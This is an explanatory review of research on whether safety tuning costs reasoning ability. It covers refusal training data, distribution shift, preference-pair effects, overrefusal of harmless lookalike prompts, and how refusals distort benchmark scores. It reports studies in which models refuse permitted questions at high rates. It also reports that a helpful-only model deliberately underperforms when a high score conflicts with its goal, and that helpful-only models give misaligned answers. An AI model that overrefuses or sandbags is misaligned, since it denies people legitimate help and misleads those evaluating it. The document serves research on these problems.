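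The developers haven't published how they made these models, so the researchers also trained Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models to comply with harmful requests. The newly trained models developed many of the same problems, including some misalignment, which generally increased as training went on. When the researchers replaced the harmful examples in supervised fine-tuning with the same amount of harmless data, they saw no serious misalignment, so the damage came from the content of the data rather than from fine-tuning itself.

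The form of the training mattered here too. When the researchers also taught the models a coherent helpful-only character, based on a written description of how such a model should behave, most of the problems lessened, including misalignment and expressions of regret, although the models still often validated delusions. A helpful-only model doesn't have to be broadly misaligned. OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 7% of test questions, but only in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user.

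OpenAI also tested whether safety training protects a model from becoming misaligned during later training. When its researchers fine-tuned the safety-trained and helpful-only versions of GPT-4o on incorrect answers, both became misaligned to a similar degree. When they used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini for wrong information or insecure code, misalignment was strongest in the helpful-only version. The effect of leaving out safety training may depend on the model or on how it learns the bad behaviour.

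These side effects don't refute the claim that safety tuning harms reasoning more, because none of them is a loss of reasoning ability. Training a model to comply with every request also differs from ordinary helpfulness tuning. But the side effects make helpful-only models a poor baseline. The fellowship researchers also mixed mathematics problems into the training to maintain general capabilities, so a difference in mathematics scores between one of their models and the original could come from the added mathematics training.

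A helpful-only model may also score badly on purpose. The researchers gave models simple arithmetic problems along with information suggesting that a high score would interfere with the models' assigned goal. The helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.5 deliberately underperformed much more often than the ordinary version, partly because the ordinary version often recognized the setup as a test and rejected it. Normal benchmarks don't create this conflict, but a lower score can evidently reflect a model's priorities as well as its ability.

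### What outsiders can't tell from released models

The leading models are safety-trained and also very good at reasoning, which shows that a developer can build a model with both qualities. The safety data may still have weakened their reasoning, because the developer may have made up for the loss in other ways. Suppose safety data lowers a model's mathematics score by three points, and extra mathematics problems raise it by five. Outsiders see a safe model that has improved by two points, and can't tell that it might have improved by five without the safety data.

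Separating the two effects requires knowing how much safety data the developer used, when the model trained on it, and what else changed at the same time. Anthropic describes the data for both Claude models only as a "proprietary mix" from several broad sources. Developers can also test many versions and correct any losses they find before release. When they do, the released model is one in which the corrections worked, so it is weak evidence about what safety data does without them.

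It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and blame safety training for a result that may have another cause. On a test of factual knowledge without web access, Claude Sonnet 5 declined to answer 26.6% of questions, more than any other model in Anthropic's comparison, and had the lowest share of correct answers. Anthropic discloses that it had flagged the second half of the training run as unhealthy, and that this may partly explain the result. Without that disclosure, outsiders would have had no reason to consider this explanation and might have blamed excessive caution from safety training.

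The experiment by Jagadeesh and colleagues avoids most of these problems without revealing OpenAI's data. The other 95% of the mix was the same for both copies, so readers don't need to know what was in it to interpret the difference between them. They would need to know more about it to predict whether the same 5% would be as harmless in another company's mix, particularly one with less mathematics and science to maintain those skills.

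## Training on responses the model would not have written

Huang and colleagues suspected that training on SafeChain did little harm to a DeepSeek model because a related model had written the data. Their idea has since become a common explanation of the safety tax. According to this explanation, a model would rarely write the stock refusals in most safety data, so learning them changes it a lot, and those changes also affect how it does mathematics.

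Unlikely text has a larger effect in supervised fine-tuning because of the loss. The loss for each token in a training response is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the token. Training raises the token's score in proportion to $1-p$, which is 0.05 for a token the model gave 95% probability and 0.98 for one it gave 2%, about twenty times as large. A response in the model's own style consists mostly of likely tokens. But a reasoning model almost never opens its thinking with "I should not answer this question!", and DirectRefusal repeats this opening 1,000 times, so the changes go in the same direction and add up.

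If models lose reasoning ability because they train on unfamiliar text, and not because the training is for safety, a model should lose little when it learns to refuse in its own words and a lot when it imitates another model's answers to harmless questions.

### Refusals in the model's own words

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, whose authors include Huang, tests this directly. The researchers gave s1.1-7B, a smaller version of the model in *Safety Tax*, the thinking and answer from each training example and asked it to rewrite them in its own words. They kept the original text if a rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the rewriting task. They then trained all the model's weights for five passes on either the original or the rewritten examples, with the same settings.

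They did this with DirectRefusal, STAR-1 and a third dataset, R1-ACT. Most of R1-ACT's 959 examples are harmful requests, each followed by thinking that concludes the request is harmful and ends with a stock sentence, with no answer after it. Another 100 are harmless requests with full answers. The reasoning scores below are averages over GPQA, MATH500, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The safety scores are averages over three sets of harmful requests.

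| Training data | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten text | Safety, original text | Safety, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | – | 38.3 | – |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting prevented 77% of the loss from DirectRefusal and 58% of the loss from R1-ACT, with little or no reduction in safety. Results with DirectRefusal were similar for the 32-billion-parameter version of the model, on a slightly different set of tests. Its average score fell from 68.4 to 47.0 with the original text and to 60.1 with the rewritten text.

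With STAR-1, rewriting prevented only 20% of the loss. STAR-1 already contains several paragraphs of thinking for each request, so rewriting may have had less to repair. Even with responses rewritten in the model's own words, training on the three datasets left the model 9 to 16 points below where it started.

In one published example, the rewriting changed the thinking from "I should not answer this question!" to "For safety, I must not answer this question.", which is still a single sentence. If this example is typical, most of the recovery came without a return to long thinking, so training a model to think briefly can't be the whole reason that DirectRefusal does so much harm.

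But rewriting presumably also replaced 1,000 copies of one sentence with many different sentences, and in the same example it lengthened the refusal's ending with suggestions for legal online businesses. Less repetition or fuller answers could explain some of the recovery. The researchers didn't test paraphrases by an unrelated model, which would have varied the wording just as much without bringing it closer to the style of the model being trained.

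The scores also depend on the test setup, which allowed 5,000 tokens for thinking and answer together, a tight limit for a reasoning model. Before any safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7 on MMLU-Pro, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't write long chains of thought, scored 57.4. Some of the lost points may therefore come from answers that hit the token limit or weren't in a format the grader could use.

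### How much foreign text it takes

The researchers also varied the amount of DirectRefusal data. Reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% with 100 examples to 16.4% with 600. But more examples also mean more updates, so one would expect a larger loss no matter who wrote them.

A second experiment avoids this problem by fixing the total at 600 examples and changing only the share that the model had rewritten. Accuracy rose from 29.0% with no rewritten examples to 66.4% when all of them were rewritten. Both experiments included training on 600 original examples, but accuracy was 16.4% in the first and 29.0% in the second. Repeated runs can evidently differ by more than ten points, but the improvement from rewriting is about three times as large as this discrepancy.

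In both experiments, the researchers compared each tuned model's solutions to MATH500 problems with the original model's solutions, and found that similarity and accuracy mostly rose and fell together. They treat this as evidence that distribution shift causes the loss, but the evidence is weak because a model that stops working through problems will produce solutions that are both wrong and unlike the original ones. Measuring how unfamiliar the training data were to the model before tuning would be a better test.

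Training on only ten examples raised the model's safety score from 38.3 to 89.3 with DirectRefusal, 98.2 with STAR-1 and 88.4 with R1-ACT. The model must already have been able to recognize harmful requests, and the training mainly prompted it to refuse them. The other 990 examples in DirectRefusal added about ten points of safety, while reasoning continued to decline between the 100th and 600th examples. The researchers give no reasoning scores for the ten-example models. These models also refused at least 48% of the harmless questions in a test of overrefusal.

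### Two models exchange their data

In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had each model write the responses in its safety data from scratch. Before each harmful request, they added an instruction telling the model that the request was harmful and that it should refuse. They added no such instruction to harmless requests. They kept the responses that Llama-Guard classified as safe and trained the model on them with the instruction removed.

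They also worked out which safe responses require the least change. Suppose that $\alpha$ is the share of a model's own responses to some prompt that are already safe, and that $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{+}$ is the model's own distribution of responses with the unsafe ones removed. For any distribution $r$ that contains only safe responses,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=-\log\alpha+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{+})$$

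The term $-\log\alpha$ is the least the model must change to become safe. If a quarter of its responses are already safe, this term is $\log 4$, or about 1.4, for a whole response. The other term is zero only if the training data have the same distribution as the model's own safe responses, and it is larger when someone else writes them.

A model can find someone else's wording much less predictable than its own. Lee and colleagues measured this using perplexity, which is lower when a model finds a text more predictable. Qwen3-1.7B had a perplexity of 1.55 on its own safety data and 7.35 on STAR-1, so it gave a typical token a probability of about 65% in its own data and 14% in STAR-1. This is an average gap of about 1.6 per token in natural log probability, although part of the gap may only reflect more varied text in STAR-1.

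Lee and colleagues tested whether it matters which model writes the training data. They had Qwen3-1.7B and a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters write data by the same method, then trained each model on the other's data. Both lost reasoning ability. Qwen3 lost 22.6 points, compared with half a point when it trained on its own data. Its score fell to about 42, well below the DeepSeek model's 54, so the loss was more than a drop to the weaker model's level.

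The exchange is strong evidence that unfamiliar text can do great damage, since the models were similar in size and used the same prompts. But the data included both refusals and answers to harmless requests, and the experiment can't show which did the damage.

Training on text the model would not have written doesn't always have this effect. Lee and colleagues used low-rank updates throughout, and DirectRefusal lowered Qwen3-4B's score by only 0.2 points and slightly improved the 8B model's. Reasoning can also suffer when the wording is familiar. When they removed the thinking from refusals that DeepSeek's 8B model had written itself, its reasoning score after training was 64.1 instead of 67.6. Missing thinking and unfamiliar wording therefore look like separate causes, and DirectRefusal combines them.

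### Foreign answers to harmless questions

If unfamiliar text is the problem, it should do similar damage in training that has nothing to do with safety. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on this in *Retaining by Doing*. They fine-tuned smaller models on correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for one of three tasks: following instructions, multiple-choice questions from MMLU, or Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. They measured the average change in performance on the other tasks, which included a mathematics test and two safety tests. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same tasks with GRPO.

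| Training task | Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B, imitation | Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | −27.8 | −3.4 | −5.6 | −0.2 |
| MMLU questions | −38.5 | +0.2 | −14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown | −36.4 | +0.5 | −29.2 | +0.3 |

None of this training aimed at refusal, and all the answers were correct, yet the Llama model's losses are close to the 39 points that s1.1-7B lost after training on DirectRefusal. Some of the damage must have been to safety, because two of the tests measure it and ordinary fine-tuning often weakens it. But Chen and colleagues also tested general conversation separately, and there the Llama model's answers won 41.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 before training. That share fell to 23.5% after the model imitated answers to instructions, 11.6% after it imitated answers to MMLU questions, and zero after it imitated answers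 to Countdown puzzles.

Of the three tasks, instruction following is the most like helpfulness training, and it harmed both models the least. The safety studies used different training settings and tests, so this result does not show that helpfulness data do less harm than safety data. A strict comparison would need helpful answers and refusals that are equally improbable for the same model. The main prediction still holds that a model can lose a great deal of ability by imitating someone else's good answers to harmless questions.

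### Why a model's own text can go stale

Full training on self-written data does more harm than the low-rank results of Lee and colleagues suggest. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the method while training all the weights of five reasoning models. The models' average score on five mathematics, science and programming tests fell from 68.3 to 63.8 after training on the original SafeChain responses, and to 64.8 after training on responses the models had written themselves. Using self-written responses therefore prevented less than a quarter of the loss.

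This is probably because the model changes during training while its data stay the same. After a few hundred updates, it is imitating responses by an earlier version of itself. On-policy training avoids this by having the current model write new responses throughout training.

Fu and colleagues also built an on-policy method for safety. The model answers a harmful request, and at each step of the answer a frozen copy of the original model, instructed to refuse, assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's, so nothing needs to change where the two already agree. The average score after this training was 67.9, almost the same as before, and the models were safer than those trained on the self-written data.

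Fu and colleagues found that the cautious copy and the original model differ most on the first ten tokens of a response, and much less after about thirty. Many of the differences are in openings such as "Sure" and "Here". Supervised fine-tuning weights every token equally in the loss, so it also trains the model on hundreds of later tokens that have little to do with whether it refuses.

Their comparison changes two things at once, because the on-policy method also replaces imitation with token-by-token guidance. The gain over self-written data was also uneven. It was 8.7 points on HumanEval and 4.5 on GPQA, but only 0.9 on GSM8K and 1.5 on MATH500.

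Chen and colleagues separated the factors more cleanly, though not for safety training. They tested two small models on three tasks. Imitating the starting model's own correct answers caused less forgetting than imitating Llama-3.3-70B in three of the six pairings of model and task, and more in the other three. GRPO never lowered scores by more than 1.6 points. When the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, supervised fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting relative to GRPO. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except for the Llama models on instruction following. Training on text the model has recently written therefore seems to matter more than the choice of algorithm or an explicit penalty on change.

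In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) suggest why a model may lose other abilities when trained on responses it would not have written. They trained a small network to tell whether a handwritten digit is even or odd, and accepted any even digit as a correct label for an image of an even digit, so many sets of labels were equally correct. Imitation forces the network to learn whichever labels the researchers chose, while reinforcement learning strengthens correct labels that the network already tends to give. Similarly, there are many good ways to refuse a request, and a safety dataset makes the model learn one that somebody else chose.

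In this experiment, the KL divergence between the network's old and new outputs on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the distance the weights moved explained only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. It is therefore a little misleading to blame forgetting on large changes to the weights. Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated which correct labels would require the least change in the network's outputs and trained it to imitate those. The network then forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning, so imitation isn't harmful in itself.

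The relationship is weaker in language models. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the same measure explained 71% of the variation in these models, while Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52, which corresponds to 27% of the variation. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that changes in a model's outputs don't fully predict forgetting. The paper also reports that supervised fine-tuning disrupted more of the internal circuits of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model than reinforcement learning did.

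Some forgetting may be unavoidable in small models. According to *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), limited capacity sets a lower bound on forgetting even when training includes a safeguard. This might be why the smallest model Fu and colleagues tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, still lost 3.7 points under their on-policy method.

### How a preference pair can reward the wrong change

These experiments mostly used imitation or reinforcement learning, while the direct comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness used DPO on existing pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Shenfeld and colleagues tested SimPO, a similar method that also uses rejected responses, on chemistry questions with responses from other sources. It caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning, so including rejected responses did not protect against forgetting.

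Kim and colleagues identify a further problem that arises when the two responses differ in length. DPO tries to increase the margin $m$, which is the log-ratio of the chosen response minus the log-ratio of the rejected one. Each log-ratio is a sum over tokens. If $\bar r_w$ and $\bar r_l$ are the averages per token for the chosen and rejected responses, and $|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$ are their lengths, the margin splits into two parts:

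$$m=\underbrace{\bar r\,\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\bar r_w-\bar r_l)\,\bar\ell}_{\text{quality}}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average of $\bar r_w$ and $\bar r_l$, and $\bar\ell$ is the average length. Only the quality term requires the model to treat the two responses differently.

Suppose a 20-token refusal is preferred to a 200-token answer. If training lowers the average log-ratio of both responses to −0.02 per token, their tokens become about 2% less likely on average. The quality term is zero because the average change per token is the same for both responses, but the length term is $-0.02\times(20-200)=3.6$. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss on this pair falls from its initial 0.69 to 0.53, even though the model has learned nothing about which response is better. The probability removed from these responses goes to other text, which the loss doesn't measure.

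The same thing can happen with helpfulness data. If a 200-token answer is chosen over a 20-token one, raising both per-token log-ratios to +0.02 also gives a margin of 3.6. The problem is likely in safety data because refusals are short, but any preference for much longer or much shorter responses creates it.

### Which pairs caused the most forgetting

To see which pairs do the most harm, Kim and colleagues divided HH-RLHF into five equal parts, once by length difference and once by "reference margin", and trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each part. The reference margin is the average log-probability per token of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, according to the untuned model. A large positive margin means the untuned model already gave the chosen response a much higher probability per token, while a large negative margin means training has to reverse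 that order. They ranked pairs by the size of the margin, but gave positive values three times the weight of negative ones because they had found pairs with positive margins riskier.

The table shows the average loss on their five general tests and the gain in preference accuracy, in points.

| Part of the data | Loss, by reference margin | Gain, by reference margin | Loss, by length difference | Gain, by length difference |
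|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0.08 | 3.33 | 0.38 | 3.20 |
| Second | 0.37 | 3.46 | 0.82 | 2.95 |
| Third | 0.52 | 4.02 | 1.77 | 2.26 |
| Fourth | 0.84 | 3.33 | 1.35 | 3.20 |
| Highest fifth | 3.48 | 1.75 | 2.19 | 3.12 |

The fifth of pairs with the most extreme reference margins caused four times as much forgetting as the next fifth, and the model learned the least about the preferences from them. The trend for length is less certain because it reverses between the third and fourth parts. An average over these five tests has a standard error of roughly 0.9 points, and Kim and colleagues trained only one copy of the model on each part.

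These results only partly fit the simple distribution-shift explanation. If unfamiliar chosen responses were the main problem, pairs with large negative margins should be the most harmful, because the model gives the chosen response a much lower probability than the rejected one. Kim and colleagues found the opposite, and they suggest that pairs with large positive margins make the model exaggerate a preference it already has. In such pairs, the rejected response may be one the model would hardly ever write, so training would keep pushing down text that was already improbable.

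Results from another study's method suggest the same thing. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found that chat models improved more when DPO left out the pairs that were hardest to learn. They considered whether shifting between easy and hard pairs made the model forget, but mixing random pairs into the sequence didn't help. Gao and colleagues judged only the quality of the models' responses, so Kim and colleagues' tests of the method add useful evidence. When trained on the easiest 5% of pairs, Llama lost 5.2 points for helpfulness and 5.4 for harmlessness, about as much as when trained on all the pairs. With a random 5%, it lost 2.1 and 1.1. The easy pairs also raised preference accuracy more than the full data did, so they changed the model a lot even though they were easy to learn.

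Both helpfulness and harmlessness data can contain pairs with extreme lengths or reference margins. Kim and colleagues don't specify whether the five parts came from the helpful or the harmless half of HH-RLHF. The gains of about two to four points look more like their other results for helpfulness (3.8 points on the full data) than for harmlessness (8.7). If the pairs came from the helpful half, the worst fifth shows that pairs can do substantial harm even when they express no safety preference.

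The full-data comparison between the two halves is also consistent with the distribution-shift explanation. Anthropic's models wrote most of the responses in both halves, so both differed from what Llama and Qwen would have written, and the average losses were similar. This is only a rough check, because nobody matched the halves for length or for how likely the responses were. A better test would label each pair for both goals, as PKU-SafeRLHF does, but use responses written by Llama and Qwen. If harmlessness tuning still damaged reasoning more than helpfulness tuning did, unfamiliar wording couldn't explain the difference.

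## How refusal spreads to harmless questions

Safety tuning can lower a model's benchmark score without weakening any skill, because the model may refuse to answer and most benchmarks count a refusal as a wrong answer. Helpfulness tuning seldom teaches a model to refuse, so this problem arises mainly with safety tuning. On a test that includes sensitive subjects, an apparent loss of reasoning could therefore be due to refusals.

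### Safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is the usual test for overrefusal. It contains 250 safe prompts, 25 in each of ten types, that share words or topics with unsafe ones. Some use a word with two meanings, as in asking where to buy a can of coke. Others use a violent verb with a harmless target, such as a Python process, or ask about violence in a video game.

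The researchers then changed as few words as possible in the safe prompts to make 200 unsafe ones, so that "kill a Python process" became "kill a person". Without these, a model that answered everything would look perfect. They read every response and classified it as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, in which the model objects but also answers. Any direct attempt at an answer counted as compliance, even a wrong one, so XSTest measures willingness to answer rather than ability.

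Meta's Llama-2-70b-chat fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. For example, it refused to explain how to kill someone in the game *Call of Duty*. When Röttger and colleagues removed Meta's system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation), full refusals fell to 14% and partial refusals to 15.6%. The model's weights were the same in both tests, so training alone doesn't determine how often a model refuses safe prompts. GPT-4 fully refused only 6.4%, mostly questions about the private details of fictional characters.

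### How one refusal makes another more likely

All prompts pass through the same weights, so training a model to refuse one prompt can change its response to another. Suppose a training step raises the probability of a refusal $r$ to a harmful prompt $x$. For some other prompt $x'$, the change is approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x')\approx\eta\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x')\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x)$$

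Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and each gradient $\nabla_\theta$ lists how a small change in each weight would affect the log-probability of refusing. If the same changes would make refusal more likely on both prompts, the product is positive and refusal spreads from $x$ to $x'$. If the two gradients are nearly orthogonal, the product is near zero and $x'$ is almost unaffected.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, used a fuller version of this formula, which covers every possible first token of the response. They fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and only 1,000 toxic prompts, which were paired with safe responses written by GPT-4o. The two larger models then responded safely to more than 90% of harmful prompts, but all three models also refused between 21% and 34% of XSTest's safe prompts.

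Lu and colleagues also tracked the probability of a refusal before it was high enough to appear in the model's answers. For the request "Describe what happens when a hurricane forms", the smallest model's refusal probability reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training. The model would still describe the hurricane if it always wrote its most probable answer, but it would refuse about one time in ten if it sampled its answers. The 10% may be slightly too high, because the researchers added up the probabilities of a list of phrases, some of which begin with the same words and so are counted twice.

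The researchers tested this explanation by comparing gradients for 25 toxic prompts, 25 harmless prompts that look toxic ("lookalikes") and 25 ordinary prompts. The gradients for toxic prompts and lookalikes were very similar from the start and remained so, which means the safety training did not separate them. The researchers then added a stage before safety training that taught the model to represent the two kinds of prompt differently. With this stage, the smallest model refused 14% of the prompts in OKTest, another set of lookalikes, compared with 25% without it. Its probability of refusing ordinary prompts also no longer rose. This is good evidence that the similarity causes at least some of the overrefusal.

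### A second account of the same problem

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, asked why overrefusal persists even when the training data include lookalikes with correct, helpful answers. They considered the margin between refusing a lookalike and answering it helpfully, $m=\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x')-\log\pi_\theta(h\mid x')$, where $h$ is the helpful answer. If $\bar g$ is the average gradient from refusals of harmful prompts, a training step on those refusals changes the margin by about

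$$\Delta m\approx\eta\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x')-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(h\mid x')\big]\cdot\bar g$$

In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the gradients from harmful prompts were more similar to the gradients for refusing harmless lookalike prompts than to the gradients for helping with them. Training on the harmful prompts therefore tends to make the model more likely to refuse the lookalikes too. The harmful prompts' gradients were also very similar to each other, so their effects added up across the data.

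The formula covers only the effect of the harmful examples, while the correctly answered lookalikes have the opposite effect. In the researchers' experiment, the effect of the lookalikes was larger overall. Ordinary fine-tuning on 500 examples, including 100 lookalikes with helpful answers, raised the model's compliance on XSTest from 80% to 90%. Their account is therefore best read as explaining the refusals that remain after fine-tuning.

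Both papers attribute the refusal of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to overlapping gradients, but they explain the overlap differently. Lu and colleagues trace it to the prompts, which the model already treats as similar after pretraining. Chen and colleagues give more weight to the responses, since repetitive refusals produce gradients that point in similar directions. If Chen and colleagues are right, changing how a model refuses should reduce overrefusal even if the prompts stay the same.

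*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) supports that prediction. In its experiment, Llama-3.1-8B was trained on safety responses that contained either only a refusal statement or only the reasons for refusing. With 1,024 examples, the model trained on refusal statements complied with 24% of XSTest's safe prompts, while the model trained on reasons complied with 71%. Both complied with 3% or less of the harmful prompts. Adding reasons to the refusal statements raised compliance with safe prompts only to 36%, so the statement itself seems to cause much of the over-refusal. With statements alone, compliance with safe prompts fell from 48% after training on 256 examples to 16% after 2,048.

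The papers also differ on whether the model can distinguish lookalikes from harmful prompts. Chen and colleagues found that the two were visibly separate at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat but increasingly overlapped in deeper layers. *Just Enough Shifts* (Dabas, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also found the clearest separation between safe and harmful prompts in the middle layers, with lookalikes lying between the two groups. Lookalikes that lay further in the direction associated with refusal tended to need a larger correction before the model would answer (correlation 0.63). The model may therefore detect the difference without making full use of it. The overlap in deeper layers is weaker evidence, because a two-dimensional plot can hide a separation that exists in the model's thousands of dimensions.

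Separating the two kinds of prompt internally doesn't always help, either. Chen and colleagues tried the method from *Discern Truth from Falsehood* on three chat models, and only one of them scored better on XSTest than it did with ordinary fine-tuning.

The results from Chen and colleagues also give less reason to expect refusals of ordinary questions. They found that ordinary prompts had gradients quite unlike those of harmful prompts, whereas Lu and colleagues saw refusal probability rise on ordinary prompts too. One possible reason is that Lu and colleagues started from pretrained models, while Chen and colleagues used models that had already learned to answer ordinary requests. Developers normally apply safety tuning after a model has learned to answer ordinary requests, or train it to do that and refuse harmful requests at the same time.

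### Models that refuse more aren't necessarily safer

Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured overrefusal and compliance with harmful requests in 21 open models. They collected more than 7.1 million responses on four sets of prompts and used two language models as judges. These are some of the results on OR-Bench, a large set of borderline prompts:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
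|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

The two rates were almost uncorrelated across the models (−0.03). Airavata, an Indian model, refused a large share of harmless prompts and still answered many harmful ones, while Qwen did well on both. A model can evidently be cautious about harmful requests without refusing many harmless ones.

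This is consistent with Lu and colleagues' finding that refusals of toxic prompts and of harmless prompts that resemble them rose together as they trained a single model. The audit compares finished models with different training, and some developers may have handled the harmless prompts much better than others. Hasan and Biswas also found that models from the same family tended to behave alike across generations and sizes, which suggests that the differences come from the training recipe.

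The lack of correlation is less certain than the number of responses suggests. The judges agreed almost perfectly on the models' overrefusal rates (correlation 0.99) but much less on their harmful compliance rates (0.36), and an unreliable measure can hide a real correlation. The audit's XSTest rates also seem to be wrong. They are all multiples of 1/450, which suggests Hasan and Biswas divided by all 450 prompts instead of the 250 safe ones. If so, Llama-3-8B refused 7.6% of the safe prompts, not 4.2%.

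### Telling refusal from lost ability

Suppose a model answers 80% of a test's questions correctly, and safety tuning then makes it refuse 5% of them at random. It still gets 80% of the remaining 95% right, so its score falls to 76%. If $\rho$ is the share of questions it refuses and $a$ is its accuracy on the rest,

$$\text{score}=(1-\rho)\,a$$

A model that refuses nothing but has become less able can get the same score:

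| Model | Refused | Accuracy on answered questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| Refuses at random | 5% | 80% | 76% |
| Has lost ability | 0% | 76% | 76% |

The first step is to count refusals, which many studies do by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". This takes little computation but can miss unusual wording. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of refusals in biology, first checks whether the developer's system flagged the response as blocked. If not, three language models vote on whether the response is a refusal. But a yes-or-no count misses partial refusals. *RefusalBench* (Weidener and Brkić, 2026) found that nine of 18 leading models often hedged but still helped with biology requests that could serve good or bad purposes.

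Scoring only the questions the model answered recovers the original 80% in the example, but only because the refusals were random. Suppose the model would get 80 of 100 questions right but refuses five of those 80. It then gets 75 of the other 95 right, or 78.9%. If it instead refuses five that it would have got wrong, it gets 80 of 95 right, or 84.2%. Its accuracy on answered questions can therefore vary by more than five points with no change in ability.

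The distortion can be much larger in practice. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B to refuse hazardous biology questions and then tested it on the virology questions in MMLU, without showing it the answer options. The trained model refused 48.2% of the questions and got 41.9% of the others right, compared with 34.3% of all the questions before the training. Because refusals counted as wrong answers, its overall accuracy fell to 21.7%, which on its own looks like a serious loss of knowledge.

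The tuned model probably refused the harder questions, rather than learning virology from its refusal training. If it had kept all its knowledge, it would have got only about 26% of the refused questions right. A fairer comparison would score the untuned model on the same questions that the tuned model answered, but it still couldn't show what happened to the tuned model's knowledge on the half it refused. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, had the same problem when it tested an unreleased model on protein design. After a correction for refusals, the model seemed on par with leading ones, but it refused so often that further analysis was difficult.

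Asking the refused questions again can fill in some of the missing answers. The new prompt might explain that the question comes from a published exam and ask for only a letter. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, found that stricter instructions about the answer format generally reduced refusals on opinion surveys, though not for the model that refused most. *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark for finding and exploiting security flaws, reran refused tasks with the same prompt. Models had refused in only six of 648 attempts to write or revise an exploit, so the reruns could hardly affect the scores.

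The untuned model needs the same new prompt and the same number of attempts, or the tuned model has an advantage. If the tuned model then matches the untuned one, it had only become less willing to answer. If it keeps refusing, its ability remains unknown. Explaining a request doesn't always prevent a refusal. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) reports that models still refused security requests with suspicious vocabulary when users said they had permission.

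### Refusal rates on knowledge, biology and security questions

A model can refuse a large share of the questions on an ordinary knowledge test. The model that Lee and colleagues trained to refuse declined 97 of 166 virology questions in their multiple-choice version. Wang and colleagues read Llama2-7b-Chat's written answers and found that it refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" section. Scoring by option probabilities would have hidden those refusals. Lu and colleagues scored their general tests that way, so their finding that general ability held up doesn't rule out refusals on those tests.

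A model's score on GPQA can depend heavily on how refusals are counted. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that in tests by the benchmarking company Vals AI, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 93.2% on GPQA when an older Claude model answered the questions it refused, but 55.6% when refusals counted as failures. It must therefore have refused at least 37% of the questions. Counting refusals as failures lowered its overall score across Vals AI's tests by only 0.2 points, because most of the tests rarely triggered a refusal.

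These refusals are weak evidence about preference tuning, because they came from separate classifiers that check for dangerous topics. R&D World describes two models with identical weights, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 scored 84.3 on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, and Mythos 5 scored 88.0. Safety refusals occurred in 20.9% of Fable 5's trials. If all of those trials had counted as failures, Fable 5 could have scored at most 79.1, so some must have earned credit, perhaps because the older model took over.

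Rates vary even more on questions from working biologists. Weidener and Brkić gave 19 leading models the same biological research prompts and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, refusal rates on routine tasks ranged from 7% to 74%, and most refusals came from the systems developers use to deliver the models rather than from the models themselves. Anyone comparing models therefore needs to record where each refusal came from.

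The pattern is similar in security, but the refusal rates are lower. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, models refused 12.2% of 2,390 requests from people defending computer systems in an authorized competition. They refused 30.5% of requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without such words.

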